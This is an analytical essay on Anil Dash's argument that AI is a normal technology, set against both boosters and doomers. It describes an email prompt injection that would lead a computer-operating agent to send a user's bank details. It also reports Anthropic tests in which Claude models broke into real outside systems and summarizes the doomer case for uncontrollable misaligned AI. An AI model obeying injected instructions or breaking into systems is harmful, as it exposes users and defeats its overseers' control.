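# Anil Dash's case against both AI boosters and AI doomers

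## Who Anil Dash is and which two camps he argues against

Anil Dash is an American technology entrepreneur and writer who has blogged since 1999. Much of his recent blogging is about artificial intelligence, particularly large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on enormous amounts of text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Dash thinks LLMs are a useful but ordinary technology. He also thinks that people who talk about them in near-religious terms make it harder to see the harm that a few large companies, which he calls Big AI, do in building and selling them.

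This sets him against two groups that disagree with each other about almost everything else. Boosters think AI will soon bring vast benefits and that people should adopt it as fast as possible. "Doomers" is a common and often dismissive name for people who think advanced AI may well kill humanity or permanently disempower it, a danger usually called existential risk.

Dash spends more time on the boosters than on the doomers, criticizing companies, investors and executives by name and at length. Readers have to piece together his answer to the doomers from short remarks and from an essay by two computer scientists whose phrase he has borrowed.

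### Dash's career and his quarrel with the industry

*About Anil Dash* describes Dash's two decades of making internet software. He was chief executive of Glitch, a company that ran an online community where programmers made things, until the cloud company Fastly bought it in 2022. He writes that under his leadership, Glitch became the first technology startup to voluntarily recognize its workers' union. He sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, and spent ten years on the board of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. He also helped create the earliest version of what became NFTs, the blockchain tokens that record who owns a digital item.

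His complaints about the industry long predate ChatGPT. In *The Web in Danger*, Dash (2009) warned that both money and attention were flowing to proprietary platforms whose owners wanted to undermine the open web, and he insisted that the problem was as much political as technical. In *How do we reform tech*, Dash (2016) put the exclusion of women and people of color near the top of his list of the industry's harms, along with the economic insecurity that startups create when they set out to destabilize a line of work.

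Investors have become his main target since then. In an interview with Gazetteer SF, *‘They’ve pickled each others’ brains’* (2026), he used Uber to explain why. Uber had only lost money before it went public, yet its early backers made billions when it did. He said investors learned that a great story and a legal monopoly can pay off whether or not the business ever makes sense, and he sees the same pattern in crypto and now in AI. Dash returned to the subject in September 2026 with a series on what he calls "Cancer Capital". He points out that a firm managing $50 billion at a 2 percent annual fee collects $1 billion a year even if every company it funded fails. He singles out Andreessen Horowitz and says the firm and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, put $115.3 million into the 2026 midterm elections.

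He makes these attacks as an insider. As a chief executive, he raised tens of millions of dollars from venture capitalists, and he mentions this to head off the charge of sour grapes.

So when Dash turned to AI, he already distrusted the people funding it, which probably explains why he looks so hard at who is making a claim and what they stand to gain. This habit can mislead him, since a self-interested person's forecast can still be correct. His own record as a judge of technology is also open to question. Bjarnason (2024), a web developer in Iceland, called Dash's 2023 post correct in *Today’s AI is unreasonable*, a note named after the post. But he still distrusted Dash's judgement because of a thread describing web3, a wave of blockchain-based internet services, as too big to fail.

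Dash's archive runs to more than two million words, and he warns readers that older pieces may not reflect his current views. The safest evidence of those views is therefore what he wrote in 2025 and 2026. There is plenty of it, and he was still posting in the second half of November 2026.

### Boosters and doomers in their own words

Company leaders and investors have put the booster position most plainly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, begins his essay *Three Observations* with the company's mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and he writes that systems pointing toward AGI are coming into view. AGI is roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though people dispute the term and Altman grants that it is "weakly defined".

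Marc Andreessen used grander language in 2023, when he called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", the substance that was supposed to turn base metal into gold. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), who quote the line in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that people who write this way treat AGI less as a technology than as a solvent that will dissolve the faults of human institutions and leave only progress behind.

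The best-known recent statement of the doomers' case is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking. The software critic Internet of Bugs is hostile to the argument, but *AI Doomer Doublethink* lays out its steps as follows. Superintelligence will arrive too fast for people to keep up, and it will be misaligned, meaning it will pursue goals its makers did not intend. It will outclass people so thoroughly that they will be unable to stop it when it acts against them, and they may not even have time to mount a defense. The only protection is never to build it, so governments should make building it illegal.

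Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not understand what the Spanish ships meant until far too late. Internet of Bugs calls this an argument from ignorance. The objection has some force, because the comparison shows how a weaker side might lose without understanding how, but gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would be hostile. The step about misalignment has to supply that reason, and rejecting the analogy does not answer that step.

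The labels "booster" and "doomer" are both crude. According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, most of the people now known as doomers first called themselves advocates of "AI safety", but gave up the name after groups with concerns smaller than human extinction adopted it. The camps also overlap, since some people who sell AI also fear it. Anthropic sells the Claude models, but according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, its leaders were so worried about the hacking ability of one of them, Mythos, that in April 2026 they delayed its general release. They gave it first to selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that those companies could prepare defenses. In July the journalist Garrison Lovely welcomed what he called the AI industry's biggest letter yet, but argued in *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* that it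 did not go far enough.

Dash has said little about whether the fears are justified. In *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over*, Dash (2026) discussed the Trump administration's decision to suspend access to Anthropic's newest product. He thought the officials' investments in competing companies made it impossible to judge the real risks, because nobody involved was "an honest broker". That is a reason to doubt the people reporting a danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. In *Endgame for the Open Web*, Dash (2026) used "existential" to describe a threat to the web's survival from very rich men trying to control its independent parts.

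### AI as normal technology

Dash borrowed the phrase from Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), whose theory is more developed than his own. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of 15 April 2025, they say that the title is a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. Someone might accept the description but not the prediction, agreeing that AI is only a tool at present while expecting it to become something else.

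Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool, and argue that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor much help in understanding its effects on society. They predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades. They separate inventing AI methods from building applications, and both from adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. Each stage moves at its own speed, so a major advance in AI methods does not immediately transform the economy. They expect people and organizations to stay in charge even when AI is far more capable, with a growing share of jobs consisting of controlling it.

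Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so will take neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They think governments should aim for resilience, which means being able to adapt quickly to unforeseen harms instead of trying to predict and prevent every one. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

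"Normal" is a confusing word here, because Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to electricity and the internet, which transformed whole societies. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", a habit they find in utopian and dystopian forecasts alike. Boosters and doomers both assume that AI is a different kind of power from earlier technologies. Boosters expect this new species to enrich humanity, while doomers expect it to kill everyone. If it never appears, both forecasts lose their main support. But the shared assumption could be true, so Narayanan and Kapoor still need their separate arguments about slow adoption and human control.

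They also limit their claim to the median outcome, the middle of the range of possible futures, and attach no probabilities to it. This matters for existential risk because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten can accept that the median future is fairly ordinary and still want drastic precautions.

So many readers misunderstood the essay that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a second one, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025 to correct them. It first addresses the misreading that "normal" means mundane or predictable. They reply that powerful technologies have often had social effects that nobody foresaw, and that AI already has some. "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot feeds a user's delusions, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not happened. They admit that "AI as Technology" would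 have been a better title, if they had thought it would get the point across.

A more consequential mistake is to read Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that AI will stop improving. They found it strange that interest in the essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Their timelines are slow because adoption is slow, even when capabilities improve quickly. They note that almost a year after OpenAI first put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Air traffic controllers still rely on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. By the same reasoning, no single breakthrough or flop should count for or against their thesis. This makes the thesis sturdy, but also hard to test with the news that usually changes opinions about AI.

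The guide also contains their largest concessions. They write that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. They do not expect even this to produce superintelligence, because they think the bottlenecks lie outside the technology. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a rival forecast in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, sees self-improvement as a crux of the dispute.

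*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply also from the AI-risk side, suggests that the essay stays popular mainly because people, including the reply's author, would like it to be true. That may be so, but evidence from hospitals is more useful for judging claims about AI. In Prospect in 2025, Ethan Zuckerman recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had declared nine years earlier that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since deployed more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did then. This fits the prediction of slow change well, though one occupation at one hospital cannot settle what much stronger systems would do. Zuckerman sympathized with the argument but still worried about the word "normal".

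In *The Majority AI View*, Dash (2025) credits Narayanan and Kapoor by name. He says people in the industry want everyone to treat AI as a normal technology, open to the same criticism and controls as any other, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor prescribe. The post does not discuss whether adoption will take decades or whether people could control a superintelligent system.

The gap matters because Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. Dash's use of their phrase therefore doesn't show that he accepts their full answer to the doomers. Using it at least doesn't conflict with his concern about the harms he cares about most, since, as a legal scholar reviewing their essay for Jotwell observes, its argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental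 damage.

Dash's main texts on AI are *Today's AI is unreasonable* (2023), *What Would "Good" AI Look Like?* (May 2025), *The Majority AI View* (17 October 2025), *Endgame for the Open Web* (27 March 2026), *(One) Good AI Is Here* (28 April 2026), *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over* (15 June 2026), *How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI* (23 June 2026) and *Why shaming people about AI slop isn't enough to stop Big AI* (21 August 2026). He filed his post of 18 November 2026, *The new robber barons aren't ready for the fight*, under Silicon Valley and "humane tech" instead of AI.

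## What he thinks AI can and cannot do

### The 2023 objection

Dash made his main technical argument against LLMs in *Today's AI is unreasonable*, written in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. The title is a play on the word "reasonable". Dash wrote that engineers need to be able to reason about a system, that is, to work out beforehand what it will do with a given input. Otherwise they can't safely build on top of it.

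His best example was debugging. A programmer who hears about a bug first tries to make it happen again. She can then change something, rerun the program and see whether the bug is gone. This works because an ordinary program normally does the same thing given the same input. An LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the method fails at the first step.

Dash concluded that nobody could make falsifiable assertions about the technology, meaning ones that an observation could prove wrong. He also compared its shifting answers to the way abusers keep their victims off balance. The comparison makes his argument more emotional but doesn't support it, because something can be unpredictable without being manipulative, as a pair of dice is.

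The answers vary because an LLM calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most likely option. But a small change in the wording of a question could still change the answer, and nobody could reliably predict how. Dash's complaint about "unknown and unknowable reasons" is therefore harder to resolve than his complaint about repeatability.

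### From chatbots to coding agents

By October 2025, Dash was writing that LLMs "have utility", and he blamed hype and forced adoption for making the good uses hard to find. He went further that December in a podcast interview, Stack Overflow's *Settle down, nerds. AI is a normal technology* (2025), where he called LLMs a breakthrough in letting people instruct computers in ordinary language. In 2023 he had treated their unpredictability as a reason to distrust the whole technology. He still disliked it in 2025, but he now objected mainly to using LLMs for jobs that conventional code already did well. His example was an imagined office script that had run reliably for six years until a boss wanted an LLM added to it.

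By then Dash was using LLM tools himself. He told Stack Overflow that he hadn't worked as a coder for many years and had perhaps four free hours on a weekend, and that the tools let him build far more in that time. He stuck to the visible parts of websites, where he could read the code himself and a mistake was unlikely to open a security hole. He also used a model to improve his writing, which he kept on his own computer and had trained on his old posts, tweets and podcast transcripts. He trusted public chatbots much less. When he showed his teenager what one of them had generated about him, it included several children he didn't have.

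Coding agents, which are LLM-based programs that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision, impressed him more. In January 2026, in *Codeless*, Dash (2026) welcomed "a big leap forward", by which he meant free tools that let one person direct dozens of agents from a written plan. The tools' designers borrowed an idea from data centers, where engineers assume that some hard drives will fail and build the system to keep running. The designers likewise assumed that some of the code would be broken, so the tools test it and have the agents try again. Dash thought the tools would probably cope badly with large old programs, which are hard to describe completely, and he allowed that the approach might be a fad.

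Dash explained the difference between agents and chatbots on *The AI-Panic Cycle* (2026), a February episode of the Atlantic's podcast Galaxy Brain. Someone using a chatbot asks for a piece of code and judges what it returns, while someone using an agent assigns a task and tells the agent not to come back until the result works. He said that in about November 2025 agents began to succeed at a discrete task more often than not, and that this was the first advance in a long time that seemed more than incremental.

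Most of this enthusiasm is for code. In March, Dash (2026) repeated what he had told a journalist, that LLMs take over the drudgery in coding, but in creative work they take the most soulful parts and leave people the drudgery. In *A Codeless Ecosystem, or hacking beyond vibe coding*, Dash (2026) also gave a rule of thumb for free open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He called it "frontier minus six" because these models often match the best commercial models of six months earlier, though the gap is sometimes nine months or a year. He still didn't think they could handle every coding task in a substantial application.

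In July 2026, Dash published a free "skill", a plain text file of instructions that an LLM can follow for a particular kind of work. His is for people who write business documents with LLM tools such as Claude. It contains five tests that the LLM applies when it drafts or reviews a document, including whether the writer has thought about the audience and whether the formatting is overdone. Dash had been using the file for a while and puts it in the same category as a spelling checker. Three years earlier, he had told readers to set firm boundaries with such systems and be ready to walk away.

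### Checking an answer and predicting a system

Dash said in 2023 that nobody could make a falsifiable claim about these systems, but a programmer can make one about the code they write. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that counts the days between two dates. The correct count from 28 February to 1 March 1900 is one day, because 1900 was not a leap year, although it divides by four. The model's first version gives two, and on a second run the model writes different code that gives one. A test containing that pair of dates will reject the first version and accept the second every time the programmer runs it. The claim that the second version passes the test is falsifiable, and it stays true even if the model writes something else tomorrow.

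A good check can also make an unreliable model quite useful. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that twenty in a row all fail is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1.2 percent. A checker that always recognizes a right answer would find one in almost 99 percent of such batches. The true figure would usually be lower, because real attempts are rarely fully independent: a model that misreads a problem once may well misread it again. People can measure the success rate, but they can also get it wrong.

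Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. The function above could pass its tests and still fail when a user enters the later date first. A proof checker such as Lean is stricter, because it verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. But it can't check whether the formal statement captures the question people meant to ask.

Programmers have relied on this kind of checking to make agents useful. Simon Willison (2026), who blogs about programming with LLMs, quoted a New York Times Magazine article for which Clive Thompson interviewed more than 70 developers, including Dash. They told Thompson that coding has "a unique quality" that makes it less reckless to use agents prone to making things up. In August Willison quoted the programmer Paul Dix on a million lines of code that AI had written and then refined over a couple of months, until they ran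 reliably on millions of developers' machines. The agents had the advantage of translating an existing program into another language, so they could compare the new version with the old. Dix thought that people who dismissed the feat for this reason underrated what a good verification system makes possible.

Dash now describes testing in much the same way, telling Galaxy Brain that coders normally judge a technology by writing a test and seeing how often it passes, and that a tool with 80 percent success may have potential. He had ruled out this kind of falsifiable claim in 2023.

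Dash (2026) may have gone too far in the other direction in *Coding agents as the new compilers*. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. Early programmers used to inspect its output, but later ones mostly stopped. Dash suggests that people may likewise stop reading the code that agents write. But programmers could stop inspecting compiler output because a compiler repeatably translates a language with exact rules, whereas an agent works from English, which leaves much unsaid. Dash partly makes up for this by requiring tests, including some by a named person who is accountable for the result.

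Nobody can use these checks to predict what an agent will do next. Dash's example is OpenClaw, a program that lets an agent operate someone's computer, often with access to all their accounts. A user might ask it to list the emails they haven't answered, and could easily check the list against the inbox. But the agent takes instructions in plain English, so a stranger could email it a request for the user's bank details, and Dash says it would send them. Checking the list wouldn't prevent this, and by the time anyone checks what the agent did, the details have been sent. Developers can test such attacks in advance, but again only the ones they think of. So Dash's 2023 argument fails for code that people can test before they use it, but is still a good one for agents whose actions nobody can undo.

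### The security warning

Dash takes the technology's power most seriously when he writes about software security. In April 2026, *Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026) explained that as LLMs get better at writing code, they also get better at finding flaws in it. They had already found flaws that had sat for decades in platforms widely thought to be extremely secure, and they could chain several together in ways that he said humans would never think of. They also made attacks cheap, so criminals who once used the same exploit on everybody could tailor one to each company or person.

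The title refers to the bug that threatened computers at the start of 2000 because many programs stored years as two digits. Dash thinks organizations everywhere now face a similar rush to repair their systems, but without knowing which ones are faulty or when the deadline is. He tells readers to assume that every substantial body of code in use is exploitable. He expects thieves to steal money and identities, other intruders to hide in systems and wait, and some volunteers to abandon their open source projects because of the workload. "In the wrong hands, these are weapons", he writes. He uses the word "existential" for the threat to newspapers and civil society groups that hostile AI companies might leave unprotected.

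This danger is global, though well short of human extinction, and Dash attributes it to criminals, reckless companies and irresponsible governments. He also thinks prevention can work. The year 2000 passed quietly because experts had repaired the worst faults, and many people then decided that the Y2K bug had never been real. A warning that people act on can look false afterwards, so it is risky to dismiss warnings about AI because earlier ones didn't come true.

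Some of Dash's evidence came from the industry he distrusts. He wrote that "we've been told" the newest tools, then in limited release, were an order of magnitude better at finding flaws. He credited Anthropic with a relatively careful release but called it pure luck that Anthropic was in the lead. So he will accept an alarming claim from an interested party when he has other grounds for it, and here he could point to a series of serious flaws from the previous few weeks. Claims about extinction have no comparable record, which may be one reason he gives them less attention.

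If Dash's rule is right and open-weight models trail the best commercial models by six months to a year, a careful release gives defenders only about that long before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Dash wants open-weight models to spread because they weaken Big AI, but the April post doesn't discuss what their spread would mean for the attacks it describes.

### AGI and superintelligence

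Dash has said little about AGI by name, and almost nothing about superintelligence. He complained to Stack Overflow about an "almost religious belief in AGI", which he said was useless to him and had nothing to do with the problems he was solving. On Galaxy Brain he mocked people who treat the smallest improvement as proof that AGI, or "the AI god", has arrived.

These remarks aren't an argument that AGI is impossible or even far off, since a forecast can be useless to a programmer and still come true. Dash judges a technology by trying it on a job and seeing if it passes, which works best when failure does little harm. Doomers worry about a system that people could not stop after it failed, and nobody can safely test such a system this way.

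He doesn't claim that the models have reached their limit either. He told Stack Overflow that they were getting more capable all the time. When AI companies promise that today's product is the worst it will ever be, he answers "maybe", because companies often let their products get worse. His doubt is about how companies manage their products, so it is little evidence of how capable the underlying models will become.

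### Ordinary technology in 2026

AI has become much better at mathematics since Dash adopted the phrase "normal technology". Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version.

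AI has also proved famous conjectures that human researchers had failed to prove. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the best solution to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. All these proofs come with versions for Lean, so a machine can check them line by line even though an LLM's output varies.

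Dash told Stack Overflow that some claims about AI described things that software can't do. He didn't list them, so it is hard to judge whether he was right. But his suspicion of hype would have been a poor guide to what AI would achieve in mathematics. Mathematics is admittedly a favorable case, because a proof checker can verify a model's attempts. Progress may well be slower in work such as management or diplomacy, where people take years to find out whether a decision was right and may never agree.

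In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, give the strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view. Their argument relies on recursive self-improvement in AI research, in which each AI builds a better one. This loop runs inside a few companies that are very eager to use the results, so slow adoption by hospitals and airlines would do little to slow the growth of capabilities. The rest of society might then first encounter the technology when it was already far beyond human ability.

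Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capability is different from adoption and power. A model can excel at a professional exam without being able to do the job the exam qualifies people for, and organizations still have to learn where they can rely on it. By power they mean the ability to change the world, which depends on access, money and authority as well as intelligence. People can withhold access, money and authority from even a very capable system. On this view, a machine that proved the Unique Games Conjecture would show extraordinary ability, but the proof would not give it control over anything.

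That is a good answer about mathematics and probably about most of the economy. It is weaker for hacking, which consists of getting access that nobody granted. Criminals can start using a new model the day they get it, while their targets may take years to replace old software, so slow adoption can leave defenders worse off. Dash's April post describes this danger without connecting it to the dispute. In his version people choose the targets, and the doomers still have to show that an AI would choose them for its own purposes. But if one did, Narayanan and Kapoor could no longer count on people to decide how much access it gets.

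## Why he thinks inflated accounts of AI spread

Dash thinks that most people who build software for a living have a moderate opinion of AI, and that the public almost never hears it. He explained why in *The Majority AI View*, the October 2025 post in which he adopted the phrase "normal technology". The post is mostly about who gets to speak for the industry, and he has since added to the explanation.

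### From the owners to the public

Dash thinks inflated accounts of AI begin with a few very rich owners. He complains that people treat "the big, loud billionaires" as spokespeople for all of tech, although engineers and product managers make the technology.

Dash says the press then repeats what the owners say. General newspapers and trade publications mostly pass on stock stories about the products of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. The criticism they sometimes cover usually comes from people outside the industry and concerns the damage these companies do. Dash calls such criticism vital, but he is angry that reporters overlook insiders. He thinks the first and most credible critics of AI worked at big tech companies, which pushed them out for giving accurate warnings.

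Many people who still work in the industry could correct inflated accounts of AI, but Dash says they are afraid to. Managers and ordinary employees worry that calling AI a normal technology, or even just not showing enthusiasm for it, will damage their careers. Companies have laid off hundreds of thousands of technical staff, and he thinks they often did it brutally to frighten the people who stayed. In *The new robber barons aren’t ready for the fight*, Dash (2026) put the number of lost jobs at half a million at the start of the year and "closer to a million" by November, but gave no source for the newer figure.

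Outsiders therefore hear the owners' opinion and mistake it for the experts'. Dash tells them they have an "extremely distorted view" of what tech workers think.

In the same post, he complains about AI becoming "some weird religion that you beat people over the head with". He is evidently thinking of boosters, since he objects in the same sentence to gambling the whole stock market on AI and never mentions extinction in the post.

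In a February 2026 interview with Galaxy Brain, Dash said that AI companies compete fiercely for attention, which rewards the loudest and most extreme claims, and that the story that AI is inevitable depends on people repeating it. He described the most powerful people in Silicon Valley as living in a "hermetically sealed bubble", often in open conflict with their own employees and accountable to nobody. Less powerful people, he said, repeat the claims to show investors that they are on the same team. Many are also too new to the industry to remember anything but the crypto and NFT booms, so they assume this is how it works. His counterexample was Wordle, a word puzzle that a programmer made for his partner and that attracted millions of players without investors.

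He also allowed that some of the excitement is sincere, because the new tools are a leap forward. This makes his explanation more believable, since it can be true even if hardly anyone is lying. A founder, for example, can repeat an investor's forecast both because she half believes it and because it helps her raise money.

The part about the press is less convincing. In the November post, Dash writes that about a decade ago the industry's most powerful investors began a campaign to cast journalists as enemies, so it is odd that reporters would keep repeating the stories of people who attack them. They might do it out of caution, or because they need access to the companies, but Dash doesn't argue either.

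Dash's complaint about all-or-nothing thinking is clearest in Dash (2026), *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI*, where he says that people hear only two choices, to use the most harmful tools from companies like OpenAI or to use nothing. He blames tech tycoons for the cultural push to adopt AI, but he thinks critics make all-or-nothing thinking worse when they never mention alternatives. In a June 2026 Guardian article by Samantha Oltman about "AI absolutism", he said he could imagine "a lot of different little AIs from little responsible players" instead of a single rival to ChatGPT, and he repeated this on his blog. The article's discussion of share offerings and hype comes from Oltman and the economist Suresh Naidu, not from Dash.

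### Whether tech workers agree with him

Dash's evidence for a silent majority is that "virtually 100% of tech experts I talk to" share his view. He has worked in the industry for more than 25 years and must have talked to many experts, but they aren't a representative sample. A well-known critic tends to meet people who share his doubts, and an enthusiast has little reason to confide in him. He was more careful on Galaxy Brain, where he spoke of "the majority" of workers, excluding managers and owners, and admitted it's hard to speak for so many people.

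The largest recent source on developers' opinions is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 14,428 people who answered a question about using AI tools in their work, 62 percent were favorable and 21.5 percent unfavorable. About half of the favorable group were "very favorable". Among people who use AI daily, 71 percent were favorable, according to Stack Overflow's October summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

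Dash likes some AI tools himself, so a developer can like them and still agree with him. The answers about trust are a better test of his claim. Of 14,304 people, 48 percent trusted AI when they could easily verify its output. Another 16 percent trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and a further 16 percent trusted it only for low-risk work. The attitude of these three groups, about four fifths of the total, is close to the one Dash describes. Only 6.6 percent trusted AI for many tasks, including important decisions, while 12.3 percent didn't trust it for most work tasks.

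So a moderate majority may well exist, but the survey can't confirm that it is the one Dash describes, because neither question was about hype. A developer who checks every line an agent writes today may still expect superintelligence by 2030. The 12.3 percent are also hard to reconcile with a near-unanimous belief that LLMs are useful. Our World in Data warns that the sample is not random, since frequent Stack Overflow visitors are more likely to see the survey, and fewer than half of the respondents answered these two questions.

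Fear at work does seem to be real. Cawley (2026), in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss*, reported that most developers fear losing their jobs if they don't use AI. That fear might increase the number of daily users, and it fits Dash's account of an industry that enforces conformity. But Dash's explanation for the silence depends on developers being afraid to call AI ordinary, which is different from being afraid to refuse it. Employees should also be more candid with an outside pollster than with a boss, and most of the developers Stack Overflow surveyed viewed AI favorably.

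Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and, in August 2024, 5,410 American adults. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Forty-seven percent of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, and 15 percent were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11 percent were more excited and 51 percent were more concerned.

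These numbers count against the idea that only owners and their imitators are enthusiastic, although AI experts are a narrower group than tech workers and some of them have money or careers at stake. The numbers also don't show that the experts believe the hype, since a person can expect AI to do a lot of good and still find the industry's promises absurd. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Benton Institute's summary of the Pew report, says that similar shares of experts and the public want more control and regulation of AI, which supports Dash on that point.

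Pew's figures for the public don't fit well with the last step of his explanation. If outsiders had simply absorbed the owners' view, they should have been excited about AI, but in 2024 very few were. The step could still hold if people believed the owners about how powerful AI would become but not about who would gain. In that case, the hype convinced people of AI's power but made them dread it, and some of that dread may have helped the doomers find an audience.

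### Motives and shared premises

Hype would spread in much the same way Dash describes even if it were true. Owners would still talk up their products, reporters would still quote them, and employees would still keep their doubts to themselves. His account gives readers a reason to stop relying on what the owners say, but they have to examine AI itself to find out whether it is ordinary.

His June 2026 remark that nobody was "an honest broker" when officials suspended access to Anthropic's newest product also expresses distrust without denying the danger. An official with a stake in a rival such as SpaceX gains by exaggerating the product's risks, while Anthropic gains by playing them down, so the risks could be overstated or understated.

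Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10 percent and then hears a warning from an executive who profits from sounding important. If the executive would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence of danger or of safety, and the reader should stay at 10 percent rather than drop to zero.

Other writers go further than Dash and argue that warnings of extinction are themselves advertising. Charlie Warzel, host of Galaxy Brain, told listeners that presenting AI as important enough to be dangerous is "just good marketing". When he asked Dash why AI executives panic at their own progress, Dash said some of it was marketing and hype, but also talked about power, ambition and real enthusiasm. Richard Seymour makes the full argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), saying that insiders who warn of extinction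 mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

That may describe some executives, but it doesn't fit the many people who want development halted, since a halt would cost the companies enormous sums. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want governments to make building superintelligence illegal. The profit motive also doesn't explain people who leave. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) attacks the coverage of Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old Anthropic researcher who quit because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. His resignation is some evidence that he meant what he said.

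Coxon's resignation isn't evidence that he is right. Jones reasonably complains that Coxon gave little detail about how the disaster would happen, and that journalists then repeated other people's odds of extinction, such as a 10 percent chance within about ten years, without asking what supported them. This is Dash's criticism of the press applied to doomers. But Dash gives the most credit to insiders whose companies pushed them out for their warnings. By that standard, a researcher who resigns over the risk of extinction deserves a hearing too, followed by the same questions about evidence.

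Seymour's argument works better as a claim about the effect of the warnings than about the motive behind them. Even a sincere warning can attract money, because investors may conclude that a machine able to destroy humanity could also do almost anything else. Someone campaigning for a ban could therefore raise the value of the companies she wants to shut down. That would give her a reason to word her warnings carefully, but not to change her mind about the danger.

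There is a similar problem with dismissing both boosters and doomers because they share a premise. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument, and although Dash doesn't spell it out, readers can apply it to his complaint about religion. But opponents can share a premise because it is true. In 1945, people who hoped for cheap nuclear power and people who feared nuclear war both believed that splitting atoms releases enormous energy.

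Some critics of both extremes are careful about this. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), objects that AGI and superintelligence get outsized attention while capable models already need governing, but it still takes long-term risks seriously. Salvaggio comes closer to Dash's tone in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), where he compares a conference on AGI to a service in somebody else's church. He found the people there well-meaning and rejected the idea that they were cynics or frauds.

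Salvaggio also warns that people who wrongly think today's systems are a few years from superhuman ability may trust them with work they can't do reliably. He called the evidence for AGI flimsy and the machines "hopelessly stupid", a judgment that is harder to defend after AI's mathematical results of 2026. His warning doesn't depend on that judgment, because a system can be brilliant at proofs and still mishandle someone's benefits claim.

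Without addressing whether AI hype is accurate, Green (2026) argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that it is a problem because it entrenches the industry by concentrating money and power, spreading AI quickly through society and leaving the public with little say. He therefore thinks that teaching people what AI can really do is the wrong remedy, and that critics should undermine the legitimacy of the people hyping AI and build collective power. In his 2025 post, Dash relied more on correcting the record, by asking outsiders to listen to tech workers. By August 2026 he was closer to Green, telling critics to care more about power and winning than about being right.

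This is a stronger basis for Dash's politics because it would hold even if the boosters were right about the technology. It doesn't help him answer the doomers, though. The claim that AI might kill everyone could entrench the industry and still be true, and if it were true, that would matter much more than its effect on investment.

### Models that entered real systems

People who fear a loss of control can also point to events. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned.

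Dash's best reply would be that reckless deployment by unaccountable companies explains such events without any superintelligence. This reply is reconstructed from what he told Galaxy Brain about the agent program OpenClaw. He said that independent programmers had made real breakthroughs through patient work, and that the first thing people built with those breakthroughs was a "YOLO mode" with no regard for security. He blamed the culture of Big AI, which he thinks has made it acceptable to have no ethical limits or accountability. The Anthropic tests fit this pattern fairly well. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

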